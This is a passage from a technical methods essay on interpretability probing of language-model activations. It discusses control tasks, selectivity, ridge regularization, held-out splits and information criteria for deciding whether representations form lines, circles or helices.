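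In Wang and colleagues' seven classification tasks, the same words appear in training and test data, so the control probe can memorize their labels. Random labels were easier to decode than real ones at every checkpoint on two of the tasks, which were predicting the length of a word's grammatical link and its depth in the sentence tree. Selectivity on these tasks was therefore negative, even though the score on the real labels rose during training. Wang and colleagues explain that word identity is easy to read from the activations, whereas these two properties depend more on the rest of the sentence. Negative selectivity means that memorizing is easier than the task, and it can occur even when the activations encode the property.

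### Replacing the activations

Other controls leave the labels alone and change the activations or the directions that the analysis reads.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled values | The activations and the points of the shape | The match between them |
| Random vectors | The labels and the width of the activations | Everything in the activations |
| Untrained model | The labels, the tokens and the architecture | What the model learned in training |
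| Random projection | The activations, the labels and the number of directions | The choice of directions |
| Permuted dimensions | The labels and the set of entries in each activation | Directions shared between values |

Random vectors are the crudest of these controls. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) train a probe to classify how two nouns are related, for example as part and whole. They then train the same probe on random vectors, one for each word occurrence, and subtract its score from the original probe's. The random-vector probe can learn only how common each relation is, which matters because some relations are far more frequent than others in their data. Since every occurrence gets its own vector, the probe can't match repeated occurrences of a word, so the control doesn't measure memorization. Cao and colleagues deal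 with memorization separately, by testing only on words that are absent from training.

In a shape analysis, assigning each value a random vector gives about the same chance level as shuffling the values, provided the analysis always keeps the same number of components. But many analyses keep enough components to explain 95% of the variance. That might take 20 components for real activations, whereas it takes about 93 for 100 random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, because their variance is spread almost evenly. The random-vector control would then average an R² of 0.94, and the shuffled-value control 0.20. The shuffled-value figure is the relevant one because its probe has the same 20 inputs as the real fit.

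An untrained model shows how much of a result comes from the tokens and the architecture. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) studied the path an activation takes from layer to layer in three small language models, including how sharply it turns. They then reset each model's weights to random numbers and repeated the measurements, a control they call random embeddings. All four of their effects vanished. This is stronger evidence than shuffled category labels could give, because a curved path might have been a by-product of stacking layers, and shuffling labels doesn't test for that.

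In probing, an untrained baseline can be too hard to beat on accuracy alone, so it works best together with a control task. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network, and a linear probe on its output got 96.3% of the real tags right, almost the same as the 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

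Random projections are a weak baseline for how well a probe fits, because the probe's directions are fitted to the target. With 100 activations that vary equally in all 99 dimensions they span, a random direction has an average R² of about 0.01 for any target, while a fitted probe reaches 1 for every target. Random directions are more useful as a baseline for how much of some other quantity a subspace captures. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures k/d of that quantity on average. Wang and colleagues use random directions this way when they measure what share of the model's loss gradients lies along a probe's directions.

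Even there, the k/d baseline was too low. On four of the 12 tasks, probes trained on random labels also captured more than k/d, so part of the real probe's excess had nothing to do with the concept. The excess also depended on how well the probe had been trained. Cutting a tagging probe's training data to one sixty-fourth roughly tripled its peak excess. Subtracting the excess of a random-label probe trained on the same data brought the peak back to within about 6% of its original value.

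Random directions and shuffled labels can both serve as controls for interventions. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) test whether pushing an activation along a probe's direction changes how much blame a model assigns to a person in a story. They repeat the push along a random direction and along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Both control pushes match the real one in size, layer and token. An experiment that puts a fitted helix back into a model could also put back a helix fitted to shuffled numbers. If this preserved the model's answers just as well, the order of the numbers along the helix would not explain the result.

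Permuting dimensions is the least familiar of the five. Zeng and Wang tested whether the same direction separates the two contexts in different conditions. To estimate chance level, they randomly reordered the dimensions of the activations, using a separate ordering for each condition. This preserves the variation within each condition but removes the correspondence between directions in different conditions. The orderings must be separate because, if all the activations were reordered in the same way, a regression would have the same weights in a new order and an identical score.

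A researcher could apply this to shapes by reordering the dimensions separately for each value. Unlike the result of an ordinary regression, however, the result would depend on the coordinate system. After principal component analysis, the first few coordinates hold most of the variance, and reordering mixes them with coordinates that barely vary. The permuted activations then differ from the real ones in more than the relation between values, so a lower score is harder to interpret.

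### Codes that pass without a shape

Shuffling the values is a seriously limited control because any smooth code beats a shuffled baseline. On the bump code, for example, the line, the period-10 circle and the period-100 circle each get a selectivity of 0.60, though none of them describes the activations.

A code does not even need to be smooth. Imagine a model that represents each number by its two digits, with one vector for the tens digit and one for the last digit:

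h(a) = v(tens digit) + u(last digit)

Suppose all 20 digit vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The ten last-digit vectors are then all the same distance apart, so they don't form a circle. But a probe can assign any number to each digit vector, so it can decode the number a as ten times the tens digit plus the last digit, and the period-10 cosine and sine from the last digit alone. These are the three coordinates of a helix, and the decoding R² is exactly 1 for each. The activations span 18 dimensions, so the decoding R² for shuffled values averages 18/99, or 0.18. The encoding fit of the circle also beats its chance level, with an R² of 0.11 against 0.02. Testing on ten numbers left out at random would not reveal that the circle is missing either, as long as every tens digit and every last digit still occurred in training.

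A better control for this case shuffles only the last digits. If 3 becomes 8, then 3, 13 and 23 become 8, 18 and 28. The new labels still repeat every ten numbers, but the digits are in the wrong order around the circle. On the digit code, the decoding R² stays at 1 and the encoding R² at 0.11, so the order of the digits contributed nothing to either score. Comparing with an untrained model could also reveal the problem, because random weights could produce activations close to the digit code if the tokenizer splits numbers into digits.

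A smooth code needs a smooth control target, such as a circle with the wrong period. A period-10 circle makes ten turns over the range 0 to 99, so the natural comparisons are circles that make nine and eleven turns (periods of about 11.1 and 9.1). Periods much closer to 10 would not work, because over 100 numbers those circles nearly coincide with the period-10 circle. On the bump code, all three circles have a decoding R² of about 1.00, so a period of ten is not special. The encoding R² is tiny and roughly halves with each extra turn in this range, without a peak at ten. Comparing ten turns with only two or three would be misleading, because smooth codes always give slower functions a higher encoding R². If the model does use a period of ten, the encoding R² should be well above its values at nine and eleven turns.

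Random smooth targets test whether the exact form of the curve matters. The researcher fits the probe to random functions of the value that change about as much from one number to the next as the real coordinates do. For the period-10 cosine, neighbouring values have a correlation of about 0.81. A Gaussian process, a standard way to generate random smooth curves, matches this with a length scale of about 1.5 numbers. On the bump code, such targets have an average R² of about 0.9. The period-10 circle's R² is 0.60 higher than that of shuffled values, but only about 0.1 higher than that of the random smooth targets. The remaining gap reflects the code's limited resolution, because some of the random curves' variation is too rapid for the bumps to represent.

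Shifting every label by the same number of steps also preserves smoothness, but it is useless as a control for a circle. Moving each weekday label forward by two days only rotates the circle, so a regression fits the shifted labels equally well.

None of the 2026 studies described above uses a smooth control target. Most of their variables, such as parts of speech or relations between nouns, are categories with no order, so a smooth target cannot be defined for them. The word statistics of Wang and colleagues do have an order, but their control assigns the values at random. The closest published equivalent is the ownership test of Kumar and colleagues, which requires a shape to outperform a smooth baseline curve. That comparison is part of choosing between models of the activations, whereas a wrong-period or random smooth target only requires changing the labels and can be added to any existing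 probe analysis.

### Two objections to selectivity

One objection is that control accuracy depends on more than the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared two ordinary probes of GPT-2 with a method that has no separate classifier. This method trains a short sequence of vectors, placed before the sentence, to make GPT-2 output the tag. They ran all three on the trained model and on a copy with randomly reset weights.

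| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Reset: real tags | Reset: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Network probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, about 20 points against 41 for the linear probe. But on the reset model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn the least by itself. Li and colleagues trace this contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that the representation can't help a method fit random labels. Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the weights were reset, from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting, whereas under that assumption it would have stayed the same.

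This is a good argument against using selectivity to rank probes or models. If a model's activations don't clearly distinguish words, random tags will be hard to learn from them, and every probe on them will look selective. But the argument doesn't count against the shuffled-value control. Someone who has found a circle in one set of activations needs to know whether the same probe, on the same activations, could have found anything else. The control should therefore depend on the activations, and its chance level, p/(n − 1), does so through p, the number of dimensions they span. If number activations spanned only two dimensions, even an unconstrained linear probe would score about 0.02 on shuffled values, and a good fit to a circle would be strong evidence. Hewitt and Liang similarly describe their control as a measure of how well a probe can decode a random function from the representation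 under study.

The other objection is that accuracy is the wrong score to subtract. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A sender who uses a probe to compress the labels must also convey the probe, directly or indirectly. A probe that memorizes takes many bits to convey, even if its accuracy is high.

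They calculate the cost in two ways. The variational code sends the weights explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is an activation and yᵢ its label, α is a distribution over the weights that sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the cost of the weights, and the second is the cost of the labels given the weights, averaged over β. The online code never sends any weights. The sender transmits a first small block of labels uncompressed, both sides train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to compress the next block. They repeat this with ever larger blocks:

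L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(block i + 1 | probe trained on blocks 1 to i)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and K the number of possible labels. A probe that learns the pattern from few examples compresses the later blocks well, so the total is short.

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment of Hewitt and Liang with a two-layer network, the kind of probe with the lowest selectivity. These are their results on the real and random tags:

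| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random (%) | Variational code, real / random (kbit) | Online code, real / random (kbit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

In layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. In layer 0, before any context enters, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, so selectivity is negative, but the real tags still have the shorter code. The codelengths also stayed stable across ten probe sizes and depths, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for a setting where accuracy revealed the difference.

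Voita and Titov define both codes for classes, so they need some adaptation for shapes. A coordinate on a circle is continuous, so the number of bits needed to send it depends on the precision. The difference in length between two codes at the same precision does not depend on that precision, so the real and shuffled values can still be compared. The online code also has to add new values at each step. If it added only new prompts about numbers it had already sent, the probe could memorize the first block and compress everything after it.

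With that change, the score rewards a probe that learns the shape from a few numbers and predicts the rest. It would penalize the memorizing probe with 99 components, which has an R² of 1 on every shuffle but cannot predict a new number. It would not penalize the bump code, from which a probe can learn a period-11 circle about as quickly as a period-10 one. Description length can therefore replace R² in the comparison, but the comparison still needs a wrong-period or smooth target.

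## Regularization, dimension reduction and held-out values

Control tasks measure how well a probe can fit arbitrary labels. Researchers can also limit the probe by penalizing large weights or giving it fewer dimensions, and can test it on held-out activations. These precautions are all sensible, but they affect how to interpret a good score.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to the usual squared error. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives the objective and its solution as

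minimize ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², so w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the centred activations, y is one centred coordinate of the shape, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The effect is easiest to see one principal direction at a time. Let σⱼ² be the sum of the squared coordinates of the activations along direction j, which is n times their variance there. An ordinary regression reproduces all of the target that direction j can express. Ridge regression multiplies that part by the shrinkage factor

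sⱼ = σⱼ² / (σⱼ² + λ)

The sum of these factors is the fit's effective degrees of freedom. With no penalty, it equals the number of dimensions the activations span, and it falls toward zero as λ grows.

Suppose the activations for the ten digits vary in nine directions. In two of them, with σ² = 100 each, the activations go once around a large circle as the digit runs from 0 to 9. In two more, with σ² = 10 each, they go twice around a smaller circle. The last five directions have σ² = 1 each and include an even smaller circle that the activations go around three times.

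| Directions | σ² | Factor at λ = 1 | Factor at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-turn circle (2) | 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Two-turn circle (2) | 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| All others (5) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | | 6.3 | 3.3 |

If a target lies entirely in directions with factor s, its R² on the training data is 1 − (1 − s)². The average R² of a shuffled target is that expression averaged over all nine directions, by the same symmetry argument that gives p/(n − 1) without a penalty.

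| Target | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Four components, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-turn circle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Two-turn circle | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Three-turn circle | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled values, average | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

All three circles are present in the activations, but at λ = 10 the large one scores far above the shuffled average and the faint one far below it. With a tiny penalty, a good fit means that some direction carries the shape, however faintly, while with a heavy penalty it means that the shape is among the larger patterns in the activations. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) attributes the penalty's effect on generalization to targets that lie along weak directions with eigenvalues close to λ. The two-turn circle is such a target at λ = 10.

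The value of λ means little by itself. Multiplying every activation by ten or repeating every row 100 times multiplies each σ² by 100, which makes the same λ 100 times weaker. Effective degrees of freedom account for this, so they are better to report. Plots whose axes adjust to the data can also hide shrinkage. At λ = 10, for example, the predictions for the two-turn circle form a perfect circle with half the correct radius.

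A regularization penalty that is too strong can make a probe miss information that the activations contain. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), one penalty setting lowered a classifier's accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418.

### The direction a penalty selects

The penalty also affects which direction the probe finds. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write the weight on a principal direction as

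weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

In a finite sample, a direction unrelated to the target will still have nonzero covariance with it by chance. Without a penalty, the typical weight on such a direction is inversely proportional to the standard deviation along it, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance gets ten times the weight. Irrelevant low-variance directions can therefore dominate an unpenalized probe. With a very large λ, the weights become proportional to each direction's covariance with the target, so even the highest-variance direction gets no weight if that covariance is zero.

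Emneby and colleagues compared an unpenalized probe for birth year with a ridge probe on Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. The unpenalized probe had an R² of about 0.95 on its training split and 0.62 on held-out people. The ridge probe had an R² of about 0.73 in training and 0.72 on held-out people. They then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, to test whether the predicted decade of birth would change to match. The error was 13.7 with the unpenalized probe, the same as with no intervention. With the ridge probe it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained on the interventions.

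The held-out score revealed the problem here, but it did not in a small transformer trained on a hidden Markov model. The unpenalized probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet moving activations along the unpenalized probe's directions barely changed the output. A penalty chosen for the best prediction can thus be too weak for the probe to find what the model uses. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by the effect of the interventions, and they don't claim that ridge regression will always find a direction the model uses.

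A probe's direction can also change while its accuracy stays nearly the same. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a true/false probe whose training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 at four penalty strengths, although the features with the largest weights differed greatly.

### When dimensions outnumber values

When exact fits are possible, as with 4,096 dimensions and 100 values, ridge regression approaches the exact fit with the smallest weights, called the minimum-norm solution, as λ shrinks to zero. Hastie notes that gradient descent started from zero weights reaches the same solution. This solution puts no weight on any direction outside the span of the training activations.

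If the activations are perpendicular and equally long, the probe predicts the training mean for every new value, so its held-out R² is just below zero.

Now suppose each activation also contains a point on a circle of radius 1, in addition to a component of length 3 that is unique to its value and perpendicular to everything else. The probe can use the unique components to fit whatever the circle does not, but this increases its weight norm. The result is exactly a ridge regression on the circle with λ = 3² = 9, so variation unique to each value acts as a built-in penalty. With 100 values evenly spaced on the circle, leaving one out at a time gives an R² of 0.98, although the circle accounts for only a tenth of the variance. With ten values, R² is only 0.40 because there are fewer points to outweigh the same penalty. A poor held-out score from a handful of values is therefore weak evidence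 against a shape.

### Keeping k components

Reducing the activations to k principal components is also a form of shrinkage, with a factor of 1 for the first k directions and 0 for the rest, so the effective degrees of freedom are k. In the digit example, keeping four components preserves all of the first two circles and removes the third.

Reducing activations to k components limits the probe only if k is well below the number of distinct activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark's reduction to 100 components removes nothing, because their 100 distinct number activations vary along at most 99 dimensions. That is harmless for their encoding fit, but a decoding probe on those components could still fit any target.

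In an encoding fit, dropping components also changes what the R² measures. Suppose a helix accounts for 80% of the variance in five components, and those five hold 30% of the total. The helix then accounts for 24% of the total variance, plus whatever it explains in the discarded components.

Reducing the activations to roughly as many dimensions as there are training values can even make predictions worse. In a simulation by Hastie with 100 training points, the test error of the minimum-norm fit rose steeply as the number of predictors approached 100 and fell again beyond it. A well-tuned ridge fit had no such peak. A probe's test error could peak in the same way if the components come from a broader set of activations, such as all tokens in a corpus. If they come from the 100 number activations themselves, keeping all 99 components gives the same minimum-norm fit as using the full activations.

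Reducing the dimensions too far can remove the structure a probe is meant to find. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, distinguishes short-term from long-term options in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. Their main probing data paired options such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development", with no explicit mention of time. The first principal component held only 2 to 5% of the variance, and a plot of the top two showed no separation between the two kinds of option. But a linear probe on the full activations classified 99.2% of test examples correctly at layer 26, so keeping only two components would have lost the distinction.

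The probe's performance on new material is the strongest evidence that it found something real. Both options of a pair always fell on the same side of the split, and the probe also scored above 95% on a second dataset that did mention time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also cite probes trained on shuffled labels, which scored about 50% at every layer. But a probe trained on shuffled labels scores about 50% on held-out pairs however flexible it is, so this result does not rule out memorization. Accuracy on the real labels was already about 80% at layer 0, which suggests that word choice alone reveals much of the answer.

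Showing the score for a range of k avoids both mistakes. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) did this for probes that predict a place's location or an event's date from its name. The rank correlation between predictions and truth rose much faster with k than R² did. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the top dozen components contain the ordering, but the probe needs more dimensions to convert it into degrees or years. With tens of thousands of names, a probe on even a few hundred components is far from able to fit every value. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reduced Llama-2-7B's activations to 300 components, and R² fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

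### Splitting by prompt, value or block

A held-out score depends on what the researcher holds out.

| Held out | What a good score shows | Codes that pass without the shape |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, familiar values | The probe has learned each value's label and recognizes the value in new contexts (memory) | Any code that keeps the values apart |
| Values chosen at random | The probe can fill gaps between known values (interpolation) | The bump code and the digit code |
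| A block of values, or an arc of the circle | The pattern continues where the probe had no examples (extrapolation) | Codes whose parts all occur elsewhere in the data |

The block of held-out values has to suit the shape, as the digit code from the section on control tasks shows. That code has a separate unordered vector for each tens digit and each last digit. Holding out 80 to 89 removes the tens digit 8 from the training data, so a minimum-norm probe for the line places those ten numbers between 41 and 50. A probe for the period-10 circle still gets all ten exactly right, because the training data include every last digit.

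Testing that circle requires holding out an arc, such as all numbers ending in 3, 4 or 5. On the digit code, the probe then predicts the same point for all 30 missing numbers, on the opposite side of the centre from where they belong. If the activations lay on a circle, the other seven digits would determine the probe, and it would place the missing numbers correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test left out the numbers ending in 3, which was interpolation for a period-100 helix but would have removed one of the ten points of a period-10 circle.

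Maps give the clearest published examples. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model could have one direction per country and no map. A probe could still assign each country a latitude and longitude, placing every city at the centre of its country. Barenholtz calculated that a predictor given only the country gets an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The actual probe on Llama-2-7B scored 0.88 on random held-out places.

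Holding out whole regions tests whether a probe extends to places it wasn't trained on, and the results are mixed. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time and measured the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. For Llama-2-70B, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, where chance is 0.5. The probe put the held-out countries in roughly the right direction but not at the right position. Barenholtz held out whole continents. R² fell below zero for Llama-2-7B, a smaller language model and plain word vectors, which means that predicting the held-out continent's average position would have done better. The two findings are compatible because a rank-based error can stay low when a whole region is misplaced, while R² drops. Together they suggest that the activations hold some spatial arrangement beyond country labels, but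 not a map that a linear probe can extend to a new continent.

No train-test split removes the location clues in place names. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates from short strings of letters in each name, without a language model, and got an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.33 for New York City. The published probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 for the world, well above the spelling baseline. For New York City they scored 0.22 and 0.36, which did not clearly improve on it.

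### Tuning needs its own split

The penalty, the number of components, the layer and the period are part of the fit. If a researcher picks them by their score on the test values, those values are no longer held out. A second split inside the training data avoids this. With the numbers 0 to 99 in blocks of ten, a researcher can reserve one block, choose every setting by leaving out each of the other nine in turn, refit on all nine, and score the reserved block once.

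The inner split has to be of the same kind as the outer one. Standard software often tunes λ by leaving out one row at a time, for which Hastie gives a shortcut that needs no refitting. But if each number appears in 100 identical rows, leaving one out keeps 99 copies in the training data, so memorizing looks perfect and the search picks the weakest penalty available. All the rows for one value have to be held out together. Barenholtz takes a similar approach to the layer, choosing it on validation data for random splits and fixing it in advance when whole groups are held out.

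### A sphere of stars

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) combine several of these methods in *Sky sphere representation in language models*. They took 188 objects in the night sky: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They put each into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" and recorded the activation at the last token, which gives 4,700 activations per layer. A linear regression on the top four or eight principal components then predicted each object's position as a point on a unit sphere in three dimensions. They held out one object at a time, with all its prompts.

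In six of seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, R² reached 0.65 to 0.85 and the median angular error fell to between 12° and 21°, compared with 90° for random guessing. The probe's expressivity cannot explain these scores, because they are for held-out objects, and even on the training data, a probe with eight components fitted to shuffled positions of 188 objects would get an average R² of about 0.04. Because the probe uses only the top components, the result also shows that the sky positions are among the largest patterns in these activations.

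Predicting a single left-out object is still fairly easy interpolation. The 88 constellations cover the whole sky, so when the test object is a star or nebula, the constellation that contains it stays in the training data, as Orion does for the Orion Nebula. If the activations encoded only constellation membership, a probe could therefore place many objects roughly, even without a sphere. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, which is not far below the median error. Berdnikov and Liokumovich say that constellations did no worse than other objects, which suggests that membership isn't the whole explanation. But they report no test that leaves out a whole region of the sky, and no baseline based on names.

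Their own controls test two other alternatives, a flat chart and a three-dimensional map. The chart has the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude as axes. They modelled the distances between activations as a sum of contributions from the coordinates of the sphere and of the chart, and the chart's longitude, which jumps from 360° back to 0°, contributed nothing. They also found no consistent relation between a star's distance from Earth and its distance from the centre of the fitted sphere, so the activations do not seem to form a three-dimensional map. Neither control rules out a smooth code in which neighbours in the sky have similar activations.

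The prompts make it likely that objects with the same neighbours have similar activations, because the activation at the end of "the closest constellation to X is" presumably reflects the name that should come next. With general prompts, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the R² from eight components was close to zero. Berdnikov and Liokumovich suggest that the prompts may draw out closeness in text. They also started with more varied prompts and kept the kinds that performed better, without using a separate set of objects to make that choice. This probably inflates the scores somewhat, but it could hardly produce an R² of 0.85 by itself.

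The paper reports no interventions, so it is unknown whether the models use the sphere. Of the seven models, gpt-oss-120b had by far the weakest fit. Yet when asked directly for coordinates, it placed over 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions, far more precisely than any of the fitted spheres did.

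## Choosing among lines, circles, helices and added harmonics

A fit can beat shuffled values and predict held-out ones without settling which shape to report. On the bump code described earlier, a line, two circles and a helix all had near-perfect decoding scores. Predicting activations from the value (the encoding direction) is better for choosing among shapes, because each shape is then a regression model of the same activations, and the models differ only in their basis functions.

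### How the shapes contain one another

A helix with period T predicts the activation for the value a as

c₀ + c₁·a + c₂·cos(2πa/T) + c₃·sin(2πa/T)

where each c is a vector with one weight per coordinate of the activations. Setting c₂ and c₃ to zero leaves a line, and setting c₁ to zero leaves a circle. The helix therefore contains both, though a line and a circle do not contain each other. Kumar and colleagues also fit a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value.

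| Shape | Functions besides the constant | Simpler shapes it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | None |
| Circle | 2 | None |
| Helix | 3 | The line, and the circle with the same period |
| Ribbon | 5 | The helix with the same period |
| Helix with k periods | 2k + 1 | Every helix that uses some of those periods |
| All harmonics of period 100, for the values 0 to 99 | 99 | Every shape |

Adding a function to a shape never lowers R² on the fitted data, because least squares can always give the new function a weight of zero. In practice R² almost always rises. Astronomers have the same problem when they look for regular cycles in the brightness of stars. They use a periodogram, which plots how well a wave of each frequency fits the data. VanderPlas (2017) points out in *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* that adding harmonics to the wave raises the whole plot, including at frequencies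 with no signal.

The last row of the table is the saturated model. It fits 100 values with 100 functions: a constant, 98 sines and cosines from circles that make 1 to 49 turns over the range, and a function that alternates between +1 and −1. The fit therefore reproduces every mean exactly. The model has no linear term, but it can still reproduce means that lie on a straight line.

### The F-test, AIC and BIC

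Take one coordinate of the activations, averaged over prompts so that each of the n values contributes one number. A shape with q functions leaves a sum of squared errors RSS₀, and the same shape with r more functions leaves RSS₁. The F-test compares the improvement per added function with the error that remains:

F = [ (RSS₀ − RSS₁) / r ] / [ RSS₁ / (n − 1 − q − r) ]

If the added functions are useless, F averages about 1, and with one harmonic added to a line fitted to 100 values, it exceeds 3.1 only 5% of the time.

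The F-test assumes that the errors around the smaller shape are independent and normal with equal variance, and that the researcher chose the new functions in advance. Activations often violate independence. If a line is fitted to gently curved data, its errors at neighboring inputs such as 41, 42 and 43 are nearly the same, and almost any slowly varying function will fit some of that error and appear significant. The test also works only for nested shapes, so it cannot compare a line with a circle, or period 10 with period 11.

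The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria can compare any two shapes fitted to the same data:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, and a lower score is better. AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data of the same kind, while BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, discussed below. A useless harmonic lowers the first term by about 2 on average. With 100 values, AIC adds a penalty of 4 for the harmonic's two weights and BIC adds 9.2, so selecting by AIC keeps a useless harmonic about 14% of the time and selecting by BIC about 1%. Both criteria rely on the same assumptions about errors as the F-test, so a harmonic that only absorbs a smooth misfit can also improve either score.

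### Counting parameters across many coordinates

These formulas are for a single coordinate. An activation has many, and each harmonic needs its own two weights in every one. Kono and Kubokawa (2022), in *Consistent Bayesian Information Criterion Based on a Mixture Prior*, give the count for regressions with k functions (including the constant) and p coordinates:

number of parameters = kp + p(p + 1)/2

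The second term counts the noise variances and covariances. It is the same for every shape, so it cancels in comparisons. With ten principal components, each harmonic adds 20 parameters. A useless harmonic improves the fit term by about 20, against a penalty of 40 under AIC and 92 under BIC. A researcher who counted only two parameters would apply penalties of 4 and 9 and would keep useless harmonics nearly every time. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe their helix as having nine parameters, but nine is the number of basis functions, and fitting them to 100 components takes 900 weights.

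The number of coordinates also affects whether AIC or BIC is more reliable. With one coordinate and a growing number of values, BIC eventually picks the right functions, while AIC keeps adding useless ones at a steady rate. Kono and Kubokawa cite a proof that AIC becomes reliable and BIC unreliable when the number of coordinates grows in proportion to the number of data points. In the ten-component example, AIC keeps a useless harmonic only about 0.5% of the time, while BIC's penalty of 92 could exclude a faint but real one. Kono and Kubokawa propose a criterion that behaves like BIC with few coordinates and like AIC with many.

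With few values, plain AIC penalizes extra functions too lightly. The corrected version replaces its penalty with

np(2k + p + 1) / (n − p − k − 1)

With 100 values and 50 components, adding a harmonic to a line raises the penalty by 200 under plain AIC and by about 700 under corrected AIC. The corrected formula breaks down as the number of components approaches the number of values. The likelihood does too, because 100 values cannot determine the noise covariance of 100 components. A researcher then has to keep fewer components or assume a simpler form of noise, such as the same variance in every coordinate.

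The correction can change a conclusion. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied how seven language models represent time horizons from one day to 500 years. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each of ten horizons and projected each average onto the direction of a probe for short versus long horizons. They then fitted several curves to those ten values and counted a difference of 6 in AIC or BIC as decisive.

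| Curve compared with a logarithm | AIC relative to the logarithm, range over seven models |
|---|---|
| Straight line in the rank of the horizon | +2.6 to +4.8 |
| Power law | +2.0 |
| Two straight segments in the logarithm | −19.6 to −10.7 |
| Sigmoid in the logarithm | −13.0 to −7.9 |

Positive numbers favor the logarithm. By Gupta and Shenk's own threshold, the logarithm's lead over rank is inconclusive, and both bent curves beat the logarithm decisively. They still conclude that the models encode horizons logarithmically, and set the bent curves aside because those curves contain the logarithm and only refine it. But AIC and BIC already penalize extra parameters, so containing the simpler curve is no reason to exclude the bent curves.

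Ten data points are too few for plain AIC, though. The small-sample correction adds about 11 to the penalty for each bent curve. The sigmoid then leads in only one model, by 2, and the two segments lead by more than 6 in three. These figures are approximate because the correction is exact only for linear regressions. The ten averages fit a roughly logarithmic scale, but they aren't enough to determine whether it bends at long horizons.

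### Repeated prompts

Gupta and Shenk were right to use n = 10, the number of distinct values. Using the number of prompts instead makes every criterion overstate the evidence. For example, if a line is fitted to 100 values, adding a useless harmonic reduces the error by about 2% by chance. If the dataset repeats each activation 100 times, as in the addition prompts of Kantamneni and Tegmark, the reduction is still 2%, but the criteria now favor the harmonic.

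| Criterion | n = 100 values | n = 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1.0 | 102 |
| Change in AIC | +2 | −198 |
| Change in BIC | +7 | −184 |

In the right-hand column, all three criteria strongly support a harmonic that does nothing.

Averaging over contexts does not remove deviations specific to each number. For example, the activations for 37 may all share a component that no smooth shape predicts. If that component has variance τ² and the scatter between prompts has variance σ², the mean of c prompts deviates from the shape with variance τ² + σ²/c. Treating prompts as independent leaves out τ². If τ² equals σ² and there are 84 prompts per value, the assumed variance is about 85 times too small, so differences in fit are weighted about 85 times too heavily. A researcher can avoid this by fitting the mean activation for each value, or by including a random deviation for each value in the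 noise model.

### Error on held-out values

Held-out error needs no parameter count. For an ordinary regression on value means, a standard formula gives the leave-one-out error without refitting:

error = (1/n) Σᵥ ‖eᵥ‖² / (1 − hᵥ)²

Here eᵥ is the difference between the mean activation for value v and the fitted shape. The leverage hᵥ measures how strongly that mean affects its own fitted value. The leverages average (m + 1)/n for a shape with m functions and a constant. In a saturated model every leverage is 1, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

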